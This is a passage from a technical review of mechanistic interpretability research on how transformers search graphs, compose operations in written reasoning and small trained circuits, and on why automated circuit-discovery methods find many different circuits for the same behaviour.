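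This is stronger evidence against one search step per layer than against search in general. Attention weights and similar vectors don't show what causes the answer. In a tree, only one door leads into each room, so a model could trace the route backwards from the goal without exploring any other branch. A transformer also processes all the rooms in parallel, so it could search from many at once, and then the rooms would not appear one after another.

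### Searching from every node at once

*Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search* (Saparov et al., 2024) found a parallel search of this kind in small transformers trained from scratch. Each problem listed one-way connections between nodes, with no loops, and gave a start and a goal. The model had to name the next node on a route from the start to the goal. Finding the next step of a proof is the same task. For example, if the start is "Alice is a mammal" and the goal is "Alice can shiver", the next step is "Alice is warm-blooded".

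The model's accuracy depended heavily on its training data. Randomly generated graphs rarely require looking more than one or two steps ahead, and a model trained on them did poorly when it had to look five steps ahead. A model trained on equal numbers of short and long searches was almost always right. When the training problems required looking at most 12 steps ahead, the model could also solve problems that required 13 or 14, but no more.

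The researchers call the algorithm they found path merging. At each node's position, the model stores the set of nodes that can be reached from there, and each layer merges sets. For the chain A → B → C → D → E, it could work like this:

| After layer | Nodes stored at A | Nodes stored at C |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | B | D |
| 2 | B, C | D, E |
| 3 | B, C, D, E | D, E |

In layer 2, A's position copies what B's position holds, and in layer 3 it copies what C's position holds. The distance covered can double with each layer, so eight layers could in principle cover 128 steps, compared with eight steps for a search that advanced one step per layer.

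To identify the algorithm, Saparov and colleagues changed individual attention weights, working backwards from the last layer, and kept those that affected the answer. They then altered the input one node or position at a time to see what information each of these weights depended on. They counted a problem as explained only if an unbroken series of merges connected every node on the route to the answer. Path merging explained almost all the problems they examined in the trained models, but not in an untrained one. Many merges did not combine the largest sets available, which helps explain why the model trained on 12 steps failed beyond 14 steps. That model had more layers than it needed, so training never forced it to merge efficiently.

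These interventions provide stronger evidence than the comparison of vectors in Llama. But the models had only six layers with one attention head each, and unlike Llama they could attend to later as well as earlier text. Path merging may therefore explain how a large model searches, but nobody has shown that Llama uses it. Saparov and colleagues also accept that their models may use other methods alongside path merging on some problems.

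As the graphs got larger, the models had more trouble learning to search them. For eight-layer models, the share of successful training runs fell almost to zero. On graphs of up to 31 nodes, larger models did not reliably need less training than smaller ones. The researchers conclude that making models bigger is unlikely to be enough to produce robust search, but they leave open whether much larger models or looped ones would do better.

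Part of the difficulty may come from the training data. In *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity*, Ye, Fu and colleagues (2025) studied the related task of deciding whether two nodes are connected. They proved that a simplified transformer with L layers can do this for graphs up to 3ᴸ steps across, or 27 steps for three layers. The model learns the algorithm when trained on graphs within that limit, but larger graphs lead it to learn a rough rule based on how many connections each node has. When they removed the oversized graphs from the training data, standard transformers also learned the exact algorithm. A more recent proof, in *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* (2026), also relies on doubling, by splitting a long path into two shorter ones that the model already stores.

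A model can sometimes answer questions about routes without searching. In *Transformers Can Learn Connectivity in Some Graphs but Not Others* (2025), transformers learned almost perfectly which nodes of a grid are connected, but failed to generalize on sets of separate chains. A grid has a simple geometry, so a model can give each node coordinates and compare them. *Geometric and algebraic inference in humans and neural networks* (2026) reports a similar division in people and networks, which use learned geometry for familiar relations and step-by-step reasoning for new ones.

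### Writing the search down

A model can also write the search out. Saparov and colleagues trained models to predict the next node in a depth-first search, given the graph and the nodes visited so far. Three layers were enough for every graph size they tried, since each forward pass has to make only one step of the search. However, the task was still harder to learn on larger graphs. Larger models needed fewer examples but more computation overall.

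Frontier models do most of their hardest work by writing out intermediate steps. This spreads the algorithm over the text and many forward passes. J-space ablations in Claude Sonnet 4.5 suggest that it also makes the algorithm depend less on intermediate values the model doesn't write down.

Anyone can read a model's written reasoning, unlike its internal activity, but there is a lot of it. In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) analyzed solutions to difficult math problems by a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model from DeepSeek. The average solution had 144 sentences and 4,208 tokens, and the model generated each token in a separate forward pass. The team considers methods that explain a single pass too fine-grained for such models. Researchers have therefore looked for larger units, such as operations that recur throughout a solution.

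### Recurring operations

*Algorithmic Primitives and Compositional Geometry of Reasoning in Language Models* (Lippl, McGee and colleagues, 2025) defines an algorithmic primitive as a minimal computational operation in a reasoning process. The paper mainly studies Phi-4, a Microsoft model, on the travelling salesperson problem, which asks for the shortest route through a set of cities. A common heuristic is to go to the nearest unvisited city each time, which is quick but doesn't always give the shortest route.

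The researchers saved Phi-4's activity at layer 17 for every token of its solutions and grouped the resulting vectors into 50 clusters. They then worked out each cluster's role by reading the text around its tokens, partly with another language model's help. One cluster corresponded to the nearest-city heuristic, and others to proposing a route, calculating a distance or checking a result. Phi-4 moved between the clusters in a regular order, often cycling through the same groups.

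A cluster may reflect only similar wording, so the researchers tested whether it affects what the model does. For each cluster, they built a vector from the outputs of 35 attention heads, much as Todd and colleagues built function vectors, and added it at various strengths while Phi-4 was writing.

The table shows the largest increase in the expected behaviour for three of the vectors, along with the effect on how often Phi-4 verified its work:

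| Vector | Expected behaviour | Increase | Increase in verification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest city | Larger share of nearest-city routes | 56% | 104% |
| Propose a route | More routes | 144% | 25% |
| Compare and verify | More comparisons | 1,104% | 655% |

Each of these behaviours responded most to the vector with the matching role, which is good evidence that the clusters reflect more than similar wording. The "compare and verify" cluster is a particularly good example, because it was mostly active on the total distance of a route and its role was clear only from the checks that often followed. However, the vectors are not very selective. The nearest-city vector also doubled verification, and the distance-calculation vector tripled it. The figures are also the best results over six layers and several strengths, so they overstate the typical effect.

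Lippl and colleagues then tested whether adding two vectors produces a combined operation. One vector came from examples of finding the last node of a path, and the other from examples of choosing the node with the higher reward. The combined task was to find the last nodes of two paths and choose the one with the higher reward. Given the summed vectors and no examples, Llama-3-8B did as well as it did with examples in the prompt. The effect was weaker in Phi-4 and its reasoning-tuned version. The model must find the last nodes before it can compare them, so the result doesn't show that models can combine operations when the task doesn't fix their order.

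Researchers can also compare models by how much of each solution falls into each cluster. Phi-4's solutions to the route problem were of two kinds. Some tried route after route, and others guessed one at random and stopped. Phi-4-Reasoning, a version trained further on reasoning, was much more consistent. It used the nearest-city heuristic more often and spent more of its text verifying its work, recalling the instructions, and planning the final answer. It also did better than Phi-4 on the route problem, although it had not been trained on it.

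This improvement could come from general operations that carry over between tasks. In support of this, the researchers took vectors from Phi-4's work on competition mathematics, such as one for planning the final answer, and added them while the model solved the route problem. Phi-4 then proposed more routes and used the nearest-city heuristic more often, as Phi-4-Reasoning does. The researchers did not show that the reasoning training works by strengthening these vectors, and they note that the clusters do not always correspond to a known algorithm.

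### Does deduction look different from recall?

In *Beneath the Surface of Chains-of-Thought*, Jeong, Hwang and colleagues (2026) started from eight named operations instead of clusters. They based these on the mathematician George Pólya's account of problem solving. For example, decomposition breaks a problem into parts, recall retrieves a formula, and deduction draws a conclusion from what is already known. GPT-5 labelled passages in solutions by three open models, and the researchers tested whether a simple classifier could identify the labels from the models' internal activity.

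The researchers scored the classifier by how often it ranks a passage containing a given operation above one that doesn't, so guessing scores 0.5. For Qwen3-8B, a classifier using the model's activity scored 0.937, compared with 0.849 using the passage's words and 0.718 using its position in the solution. The operations were easiest to tell apart in the middle layers, where even the same word had a different vector depending on the operation it was part of. When the researchers stopped the first token of a passage from attending to the 30 tokens before it, the signal for the operation weakened.

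In solutions with wrong answers, the signal was almost as clear in passages with mistakes (0.955) as in passages without them (0.971). A model can therefore represent that it is making a deduction even when the deduction is invalid.

In *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode* (2026), a similar classifier seemed to recognize kinds of reasoning perfectly, but fell to chance once the researchers removed differences in task format. Jeong and colleagues largely avoid this problem because their operations occur side by side in the same solutions. But GPT-5 assigned the labels by reading the text, so predicting them from the models' activity can't reveal anything about the operations that a careful reader would miss. The text-based comparison used only word counts, which ignore word order. GPT-5's labels also matched the majority of human annotators on only 76% of a sample. Jeong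 and colleagues show that the models represent the kind of step they are writing, but did not test whether changing that representation changes the reasoning.

### Which written steps matter

A sentence can look important without affecting the answer. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (Du, Hoyle and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a geometry problem. The model wrote that it might have misread the problem, which made no difference to its chance of reaching its final answer. Later, it wrote that it might have misplaced a particular point, which raised that chance from about 52% to 94%.

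To measure this, the researchers had the model continue its solution 50 times from just before a step and 50 times from just after it:

effect of a step = (share reaching the answer after it) − (share reaching the answer before it)

When they applied this to small Qwen3 models, few steps changed the share by more than 10 percentage points. Other language models had limited success identifying these steps from the text. After special training, they scored close to the best possible on solutions with wrong answers, but far below it on those with correct answers.

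The measure can miss a step that is both necessary and predictable. If a model always multiplies two numbers correctly, its chance of success is the same before and after the multiplication, even though the model needs the product to find the answer. The same problem affects another result. When the smallest model used its thinking mode, the share of solutions that were likely to succeed from the first step onwards rose from 24% to 61%. Du and colleagues describe such problems as effectively solved before the response begins. But each continuation includes the rest of the written reasoning, so the model reliably reaches the answer but may still need that reasoning to do so.

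Bogdan and colleagues found that which sentences matter most depends on how their effect is measured. When they interrupted the model and made it answer immediately, calculations had the largest effect. When they let it continue 100 times with a sentence and 100 times with a different one in its place, plans and changes of direction mattered more, probably because a plan determines which calculations follow. They also found attention heads that concentrate on the same few earlier sentences, mostly plans and checks. Ablating these heads reduced accuracy more than ablating random ones. However, the attention a sentence received from these heads correlated only weakly (0.22) with its effect on later sentences.

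Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments be Fake?*, slightly changed the numbers in a step and measured how much the model's confidence in its original answer changed. They did this once with the earlier steps intact and once with the numbers in those steps changed too, then averaged the two effects to score the step. If confidence fell by 0.3 in the first case and 0.1 in the second, the step would score 0.2.

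About 35% of the steps in solutions by Kimi K2.6, a very large open model, to a set of mathematics problems scored 0.005 or less. Zhao and colleagues call such steps decorative. In another large model, Nemotron3-Super-120B, removing the lowest-scoring half of the steps barely reduced accuracy, while removing the highest-scoring steps quickly reduced it. But the scoring method makes the model answer immediately after the step, so it can underrate a plan that affects the answer only through later calculations.

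They also found an internal direction that affects whether a model uses a step. They subtracted the average activity for low-scoring steps from the average for high-scoring ones, and added the difference while the model read a step it would otherwise have ignored. This could make the model follow the step, including any errors the researchers had put in it. Subtracting the direction could make the model ignore an error that had misled it. A model can therefore write a step without using it in its computation, and researchers can partly control whether it uses the step.

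### From one token to 130 billion

These experiments show that models have internal directions for recurring operations, that adding some of these directions changes how often the operations occur, and that a minority of sentences in the written reasoning have a large effect on the answer. But researchers have no account of a whole solution comparable to the path-merging account of the small search models. They don't know how a model chooses its next operation, or why its choices together form a method that works on an unfamiliar problem.

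The hardest recent problems involve far more text than any of these studies covered, and a typical attribution graph explains one token. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes how the company's system proved that the equations of fluid flow can break down under a smooth outside force. About 10,000 copies of a model worked on the problem together as agents for 88 hours. They exchanged 2.7 million messages and produced about 130 billion tokens, equal to about 31 million solutions of the average length in Bogdan and colleagues' study.

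Even a graph for every token would leave out part of the method, because the agents ran code and read stored web pages, and OpenAI used another AI tool to pass the most useful ideas from one group to the others. OpenAI explains how it organized this work, but not what happened inside the model. The proof checker Lean confirmed the result without needing any information about how the agents found it.

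## Small transformers whose circuit can be checked in full

Researchers can train a transformer with a few dozen attention heads on a task they designed, then test every head, whereas nobody can trace 130 billion tokens of reasoning through a frontier model. *Circuit explained* (Tang, Lake and Jazayeri, 2026) uses this small-model approach to study a network that applies made-up rules to new symbols.

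### A made-up language in the prompt

Each prompt defines a tiny language and then asks a question in it:

- Definitions: A = red, B = blue, D = pink
- Example of the function S: B S D = pink blue pink
- Question: A S B

In the example, the output gives the colour of the third symbol, then the first, then the third again, so the answer is "blue red blue".

The network has a two-layer encoder and a two-layer decoder. The encoder reads the whole prompt, and its heads can attend to both earlier and later text. The decoder writes the answer one colour at a time, using heads that attend to the encoder's output. Tang and colleagues trained the network on 10,000 such prompts and tested it on 2,000 with new combinations of definitions and functions, where it was right 94% of the time. An earlier version of the work, *An explainable transformer circuit for compositional generalization* (Tang, Lake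 and Jazayeri, 2025), reports 98%.

### The circuit, head by head

Six heads do most of the work:

| Head | Location | Role in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Question-broadcast | Encoder, first layer | A and B in the definitions attend to A and B in the question and copy their places, first and third |
| Primitive-pairing | Encoder, second layer | "Red" copies "first" from A, and "blue" copies "third" from B |
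| Primitive-retrieval | Encoder, second layer | Each colour in "pink blue pink" copies the location of its symbol, D or B, in "B S D" |
| Function-retrieval | Encoder, second layer | The same colours copy the location of S |
| Scanner | Decoder, first layer | Reads along "pink blue pink", one colour per step, and picks up "third", "first", "third" |
| Output | Decoder, second layer | Finds the colour labelled with that place and writes it |

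The network needs S's location as well as D's because the example can appear anywhere in the prompt. Tang and colleagues suggest that it compares the two locations to determine that D is third in its group.

They summarize the circuit as a short program:

1. Unbind: turn "pink blue pink" into the places 3, 1, 3.
2. Rebind: attach the places to the new symbols, so that 1 means A (red) and 3 means B (blue).
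3. Produce: read off the colours at places 3, 1, 3, which gives "blue red blue".

Todd and colleagues found function vectors in large models, but a simple readout trained on this network's vectors could identify the function no better than chance. The network doesn't need a single vector for S, because the scanner can read the rule from the example one colour at a time.

### Removing heads and swapping places

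Tang and colleagues worked backwards from the answer using two kinds of ablation. In one, they kept a single head at a time and removed the rest, because removing just one head has no effect if others supply the same information. This can miss heads when a later head needs different information from two of them, so the researchers also tried removing one head at a time. They needed this second method to find the two retrieval heads. The scanner still received the places in the example when only those two heads were left in the encoder, but removing either one disrupted this information.

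The researchers then swapped the places of A and B in the question-broadcast head and left the scanner's side unchanged. If the circuit were the only route to the answer, "blue red blue" would become "red blue red". The output head moved its attention to the other colour, as predicted, and random shuffling of the places did not have this effect. But accuracy fell only from 94% to 76%, so the network still gave the original answer to most questions.

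Other heads account for much of the gap. Two more decoder heads do a similar job to the output head, and removing any single head barely reduces accuracy. The analysis also leaves out the MLPs, because earlier work on a different task had found them less relevant. So even in a network this small, the researchers have identified the main way it reaches the answer, but not everything that contributes.

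They repeated the search in a network with three layers in each part and four heads per layer, trained on functions with up to five arguments. They found the same roles, except that one head did both primitive-pairing and primitive-retrieval.

### One addition module for numbers and variables

Tang and colleagues' network only rearranges colours already in the prompt, whereas Exoo, Bietti and Sous (2026), in *Assign and Add*, studied a task whose answer has to be calculated. Their transformer has two layers with one attention head each, and an MLP only in the second. It reads assignments such as f = 17 and then a sum such as f + 19, and should answer 36. The sums wrap around at 59, like hours on a clock.

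There are 59 × 59 = 3,481 pairs of numbers. The researchers excluded about 30% of these pairs from training in every form. For example, if they excluded 1 + 3, they also excluded c + 3 whenever c was 1. The model answered 99.4% of sums with excluded pairs correctly. It also scored 99.6% when variables appeared on a side of the sum where they had never appeared in training.

In the first layer, attention copies each variable's name to the position of its assigned number, and the final "=" receives the two items to be added. In the second layer, the "=" attends to the numbers whose variable names match, much as an induction head attends to what followed an earlier occurrence of the current word. The MLP then adds the numbers using the kind of circular representation that Kantamneni and Tegmark found in larger models.

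Three results show that the same MLP computation serves both kinds of sum. The vector entering the MLP is nearly identical for 3 + 4 and for b + 4 when b is 3. That vector is also very close to a simple sum, V(3) + V(4), where V is the fixed transformation that the second attention head applies to a number. Finally, the researchers left out the prompt and the attention patterns and calculated the answer directly from the weights:

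answer = unembedding(MLP(V(m) + V(n)))

This was right for all but two of the 3,481 pairs (99.94%). The figure covers every possible input to the addition step, unlike a faithfulness score from a sample of prompts.

The model still needed training to combine addition with variable lookup. Accuracy on plain sums rose first, and the ability to look up variables appeared suddenly after about 5,300 training steps. For roughly another 9,000 steps, the model ignored one variable when it appeared on an unfamiliar side of the sum. It handled sums of two variables reliably only when they were at least a fifth as common in training as plain sums. Exoo and colleagues also proved that when a simplified model that can already add starts training on sums with one variable, the first update mainly directs attention to the number with the matching variable name.

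This is an easy kind of composition, because the variable's value is already written in the prompt. Attention fetches the same number token either way, so the MLP receives the input it was trained on. In Zhang and colleagues' two-step questions, the model had to compute the intermediate value, and its upper layers often couldn't use the result to look up another fact. *Assign and Add* therefore shows that a network can reuse a module when the inputs have the same form, but not how it would convert an input that has a different form.

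### Combining circuits for string editing

If a network consists of reusable parts, researchers might be able to join the circuits for two tasks and get a third. Mondorf, Wold and Plank (2024), in *Circuit Compositions*, tried this with a 58-million-parameter transformer trained on ten string-editing operations. Given the string A B C, the six operations that take a single string produce:

- Copy: A B C
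- Echo: A B C C
- Repeat: A B C A B C
- Reverse: C B A
- Swap: C B A (with longer strings, only the first and last items change places)
- Shift: B C A

To find each circuit, the researchers gave every neuron's output a switch. They trained the switches to preserve the model's answers while turning off as many neurons as possible, and replaced each switched-off output with its average for that task. They checked the method on four small transformers that a compiler had built from written programs, so the correct circuits were known, and it recovered every neuron in those circuits.

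In the trained model, most pairs of circuits shared 20% to 30% of their combined neurons. The reverse, swap and shift circuits shared 36% to 42%, but were not good at one another's tasks. The repeat circuit copied 90% of strings correctly, while the copy circuit could not do the repeat task. An overall score can hide a circuit's failure on another task. The copy circuit scored 0.64 out of 1 for matching the full model on swap, but only 0.01 at the positions where copying and swapping give different answers.

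The researchers then joined pairs of circuits by keeping every neuron that belonged to either one:

| Circuits joined | Task | First alone | Second alone | Joined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat and reverse | Echo | 6% | 0% | 78% |
| Swap and reverse | Shift | 7% | 0% | 33% |
| Swap and repeat | Reverse | 27% | 12% | 56% |
| Swap and repeat | Repeat | 0% | 86% | 0% |
| Reverse and echo | Echo | 0% | 93% | 6% |

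Mondorf and colleagues see the gains as a sign of some modularity. But repeating A B C and then reversing the result gives C B A C B A, which is not an echo, so the joined circuit can't be performing its two operations in sequence. The full model already echoes almost perfectly, so joining the circuits may simply have restored enough of the neurons it normally uses for that task. Adding the same number of randomly chosen neurons would help test this. The losses in the last two rows show that adding neurons to a working circuit can stop it from working, so these circuits are not independent parts.

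### Recombination without composition

In 2023, Marco Baroni and Brenden Lake, who later helped analyze the six-head circuit, introduced the method used to train the network containing it. Each training prompt has its own made-up language, so the network must learn to infer new rules from examples. Lake and Baroni presented the method's success as evidence that ordinary neural networks can generalize systematically. Willkomm, Woydt and colleagues dispute this in *Recombination without composition leads to systematic limits of meta-learned neural networks* (2026).

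Lake and Baroni's transformer has three encoder layers and three decoder layers, and it learns a richer language than Tang and colleagues' network. A retrained copy scored 95.2% on the standard test. But of the 200 languages in that test, 178 used a set of three rule types that had also appeared together in training, and only one contained a new rule type.

Willkomm and colleagues then changed one property at a time. Accuracy fell from 98.4% on two-word questions to 64.5% on eight-word questions, although the network had been trained on every length in that range. Accuracy on nine-word questions was 16.3%.

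Their most important test uses two functions. Function f reverses the order of its two arguments, and g keeps it. In one version of the language, the question "a f b g c f d" breaks down like this:

- b g c gives b c
- a f (b c) gives b c a
- (b c a) f d gives d b c a

The transformer answered "a f b g c" correctly every time. When the prompt included that result and asked only for the last step, the transformer was right 98.8% of the time. But it never answered the full question correctly. It usually gave "d c b a", as if every function were f. The lengths and rule types were all familiar from training, and the examples in the prompt were enough to determine the answer.

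A network that followed Tang and colleagues' three-step program exactly would fail in different places:

| Test | Result of following the program | Transformer's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar argument type paired with a familiar output pattern for the first time | Right | 95% |
| Function symbol moved to the front, two arguments | Right | 13% |
| Three arguments | Right | 34% |
| Function that returns only its first argument | Right | 1% |
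| Two functions, f and g, both combinations shown in the examples | No method | 90–100% |
| The full question above | No method | 0% |

This comparison is indirect because the program describes a different network, but it shows that the program is more flexible than the networks. The program would work just as well if the function symbol came first in both the example and the question, with the places becoming second and third instead of first and third. But the accuracy of Tang and colleagues' network fell to chance when they moved the symbol. Its heads had apparently learned to rely on the symbol being in second place, and the program doesn't include this limit.

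The program also can't explain how the transformer sometimes succeeds with two functions, because it can only point to symbols written in the question, and the result of an inner function isn't written anywhere. The transformer must therefore have another method that works for some combinations and not others. Willkomm and colleagues point out that the six-head circuit covers only a single function.

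Lake and Baroni had said that the method should succeed only on tasks like those in training, so the failures on new rule types don't contradict them. The result on the full question with f and g, however, is good evidence that these networks don't apply the rules consistently, even when they can carry out each step. Willkomm and colleagues suggest that larger models may have the same weakness. The evidence for that is much weaker, because they trained their networks only on this family of languages and trained each version only once. Larger models have learned from far more varied text and can apply abstract patterns such as ABA to unfamiliar fragments.

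### Looking for the same circuit in a frontier model

Small networks allow tests that outside researchers cannot run on a frontier model such as GPT-6 Astra. Exoo and colleagues knew which sums were missing from training, could check every pair of numbers, and could watch each part of the mechanism develop. Researchers can also retrain a small network to see whether the same circuit reappears.

Tang and colleagues leave open whether large models contain a similar circuit. A head-for-head match would be too strict a test, since even in their own small networks, two roles performed by separate heads in one network were performed by a single head in another. Such a match may also be impossible, because most large language models attend only to earlier text, while Tang and colleagues put the question first and use an encoder that can read in both directions. If the question comes last, as it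 usually does, the symbols in the examples can't copy their places from it.

A reasonable test would therefore check whether the model, like the small network, represents each symbol's place separately from the symbol itself, and whether exchanging two places changes "blue red blue" to "red blue red". The exchange would have to work in most cases, with new symbols and different wordings, once researchers had also edited any backup routes. Finding a head that attends to the right colour would not be enough, because the small network could give the right answer even when its output head attended to the wrong colour.

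## Many circuits for one behaviour

The six heads in the colour task came from a network small enough for researchers to test every head. In larger models, researchers often automate the search for circuits. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (Chen, Jin and colleagues, 2026) divides GPT-2 Small into about 32,500 connections, any subset of which could be the circuit for a task. Very different subsets often pass the same tests, but researchers usually present the one they find as the mechanism behind a behaviour, as if the others would fail.

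### How an automated search works

A common test task is to complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to" with "Mary". A connection carries one component's output to a later component's input, and path patching can change a single connection.

ACDC, a method from 2023, tests each connection in turn, working backwards from the output. It replaces what the connection carries with activity from another prompt, such as one with different names. If the model's output changes by less than a chosen threshold, ACDC removes the connection for good.

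Testing every connection separately is slow. Edge attribution patching (EAP) estimates all the effects at once, using two forward passes and one backward pass, which calculates gradients. A gradient is the change in the output per unit of change in an internal value:

estimated effect = (activity on the other prompt − activity on the original) × gradient

If the replacement would raise a value by 2 and the gradient is −0.3, the estimated effect is −0.6. This estimate is accurate only if the output changes linearly with the value. A refinement called EAP-IG uses gradients from several points between the two activities.

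Edge Pruning and DiscoGP instead train an on-off switch for every connection, much as Mondorf and colleagues did for neurons.

To turn scores into a circuit, researchers average each connection's score over a set of prompts and rank the connections. They then keep the smallest top-ranked group that reaches a target faithfulness, generally at least 80%, according to Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*. They compute it as:

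faithfulness = (m(circuit) − m(empty)) / (m(full model) − m(empty))

Here m is the score of the right answer minus the score of a wrong one, and "empty" means that activity from the other prompt has replaced all of the model's activity. Suppose m is 4 for the full model, −2 for the empty circuit and 2.8 for the circuit. The circuit's faithfulness is then (2.8 + 2) / (4 + 2), or 80%. Faithfulness can exceed 100% if m is higher for the circuit than for the full model.

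### How the settings change the circuit

A circuit can score well on one metric and poorly on another. If m were 0.1 in the example above, faithfulness would be only 35%, but the circuit would still rank "Mary" above "John" and count as correct. The opposite happened with off-by-one addition, where a circuit with 78.4% faithfulness ranked the wrong answer first.

The settings also affect which circuit a search finds. Chen and colleagues ran two methods several times on the "Mary" task, changing one setting for each:

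| Method | Setting | Average connections | Accuracy | Connections in every run / in any run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC | Replace with activity from another prompt | 353 | 90.8% | 174 / 608 |
| ACDC | Replace with zero | 2,195 | 87.5% | 302 / 6,951 |
| Edge Pruning | Reproduce the model's full output | 499 | 97.0% | 226 / 787 |
| Edge Pruning | Get the right name | 320 | 98.7% | 35 / 644 |

Activity from another prompt still contains whatever the two prompts have in common, such as the fact that a name should come next. Replacing activity with zeros removes this shared information, so the circuit has to supply it, which probably explains why it needs six times as many connections.

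ACDC gave different circuits on repeated runs that differed only in the order it visited the heads within a layer, which is arbitrary. EAP also gave different circuits when the researchers changed only the names in the prompts.

### Every explanation of a tiny network

A search returns one circuit and doesn't show how many others would have passed. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) studied networks small enough to check every possibility. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. There are several ways to build XOR from simpler logical operations. One is to check that at least one input is 1 and that the inputs are not both 1. Another is to check whether only the first input is 1, check whether only the second is 1, and accept either case. These are different algorithms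 because they compute different intermediate values.

The researchers found 85 circuits that computed XOR perfectly on their own. On average, each circuit's neurons could be labelled with logical operations in 536 consistent ways, for a total of 45,543 explanations. The researchers also chose two algorithms first and then searched the network for places that matched them. They found 159 matches, including at least one for each algorithm, all with perfect interchange intervention accuracy.

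As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations found by starting from circuits rose from 38 to 910,000. Training one network on several logical functions reduced the number, but using more than four produced no significant further drop.

These totals overstate the disagreement, since two circuits count as different even if they differ by a single connection. XOR also has only four combinations of inputs, so there are far fewer cases on which to test an explanation than in a language task. But the researchers also found 3,209 valid circuits in just the last few layers of a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones. Choosing the simplest explanation did not narrow the candidates to one in their experiments.

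### Different circuits in GPT-2

Chen and colleagues looked for the same problem in a language model. They used DiscoGP to find one circuit in GPT-2 Small, then searched again with a penalty for every connection the first circuit had used. Both circuits always chose the right name in the "Mary" task when the researchers set all other connections to zero. One had 1,158 connections and the other 1,289, and they shared only 96, or 4.1% of their combined total. For eight other tasks, mostly grammatical, the two circuits shared between 5% and 11% of their combined total, and every circuit was at least 91% accurate.

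The researchers then found 20 circuits for the "Mary" task, with an average accuracy of 99.6%. Of the 7,382 connections that appeared in at least one circuit, only 11 appeared in all 20. When the searches ran without the penalty and differed only in their random starting points, the circuits still had only 20 connections in common.

Many circuits can produce the same behaviour partly because the residual stream is a sum. Many sets of contributions can add up to almost the same total, and the answer stays the same as long as the total favours "Mary". Chen and colleagues prove that circuits with little overlap must exist under simplifying assumptions, including that removing some connections leaves the others' contributions roughly unchanged.

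This is strong evidence against a unique circuit, but weaker evidence that the model contains many independent mechanisms. Removing the first circuit leaves 1,193 of the second circuit's 1,289 connections in place, yet the remaining model chooses the right name only 46% of the time, about as often as guessing. The second circuit therefore can't just replace the first. Either the 96 shared connections are especially important or other parts of the model interfere.

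Some evidence suggests that the circuits share a core. Keeping only the connections that several circuits shared left a set of 11, which was over 90% accurate. Three of these were 86.7% accurate by themselves. They form a chain from the input to the first MLP, then to one attention head and on to the output. Removing any one of the three from the full model hardly affected accuracy, but removing any two reduced it to about 31%. With all three excluded, the search no longer found a good circuit for the whole task.

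Chen and colleagues found a circuit without the core after splitting the task by whether the right answer was the first or second name mentioned. They conclude that even the core is not essential. But each half of the task is much easier, because a circuit that always chose the first name would be right every time on one half. The result may show only that the model has other ways to solve a simpler problem.

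The search may also create some of the circuits. Training 32,500 switches could assemble a working circuit from parts that the full model does not use together. Repeating the search on an untrained network would help show how often this happens.

Benchmarks for these methods don't settle which circuit is right. Some use compiled networks, for which researchers know the intended circuit. The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB), from 2025, gives higher scores to circuits that preserve performance with as few components as possible. Chen and colleagues object that both approaches assume a single correct answer. A high score on MIB is evidence that a method finds small circuits sufficient for a task, but it doesn't rule out others.

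### Mappings that fit any algorithm

Researchers who start from an algorithm have a related problem, because they often train the mapping between the algorithm's variables and the network's activity. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that, under fairly weak assumptions, any algorithm for a task fits any network that performs it if the mapping can be as complicated as necessary.

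The main assumption is that no two inputs produce the same activity in a layer. A flexible enough mapping can then recover the input from the activity, calculate what the algorithm would have computed from it, and produce new activity that leads to the predicted answer. The mapping does the algorithm's computation, and the network only has to turn the new activity into an output.

Sutter and colleagues showed that such mappings can be learned in practice. For the "Mary" task, they tested a simple algorithm whose only intermediate value is the order of the names. With a flexible mapping, the algorithm perfectly predicted the effects of swaps in Pythia language models with random weights, which can't do the task. The test prompts were not used to train the mapping, so simple memorization does not explain the result.

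One reply is to allow only linear mappings, which can rotate the activity but not perform arbitrary calculations on it. In the Pythia experiments, a linear mapping came close to a perfect match only once the model was fully trained. The restriction assumes that models represent variables linearly. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) notes that small recurrent networks can break this assumption, but that no pretrained large language model was known to use a nonlinear representation for a causal variable.

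*Parasite Features* (2026) shows that linear mappings can also mislead by linking causally unrelated features in a way that imitates the variable researchers are looking for. In one example, a more flexible mapping made the gender of a sentence's subject control whether the verb was singular or plural.

The objection is much weaker against experiments without a trained mapping, because there is no mapping that could have supplied the answer. In the tests of binding, for instance, researchers copied a whole vector from one prompt to another and checked whether the answer changed from "pie" to "jam".

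### One circuit from two mechanisms

A search can also merge mechanisms that are separate in the model. Rai and colleagues tested this by mixing prompts from two unrelated tasks. One was addition, and the other was a binding task about objects in boxes. They used EAP-IG on Llama-3.1-8B and kept the top 5% of connections:

| Prompts used to find the circuit | Faithfulness on addition | Faithfulness on binding |
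|---|---|---|
| Addition only | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Binding only | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Half of each | 0.92 | 0.70 |

The two specialized circuits fail on each other's task, but the mixed circuit does at least as well on each task as the circuit specialized for it. Its scores don't show that it contains two mechanisms, but its connections do, since 98% of them also appear in at least one of the specialized circuits.

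Even prompts for a single task may use different mechanisms. Rai and colleagues made 32 variants of four tasks, for example by adding a third person to the "Mary" sentences, and compared 136 pairs of variants across three models. In 43 pairs, each variant's circuit also worked on the other variant. In 86 pairs, only one of the two circuits worked on the other variant, and in 7 neither did. On a list of boxes, the circuit that Qwen2.5-7B used for the first object had a faithfulness of 0.93 for that object but only 0.27 for the eighth. This fits the earlier finding that models retrieve items differently depending on their place in a list.

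EAP circuits can change when only the names change, so a circuit may fail on a new variant because the search fitted it too closely to the old one, even if the model uses the same mechanism for both. The researchers allowed for chance variation in the test prompts, but not for differences between repeated searches on the same variant.

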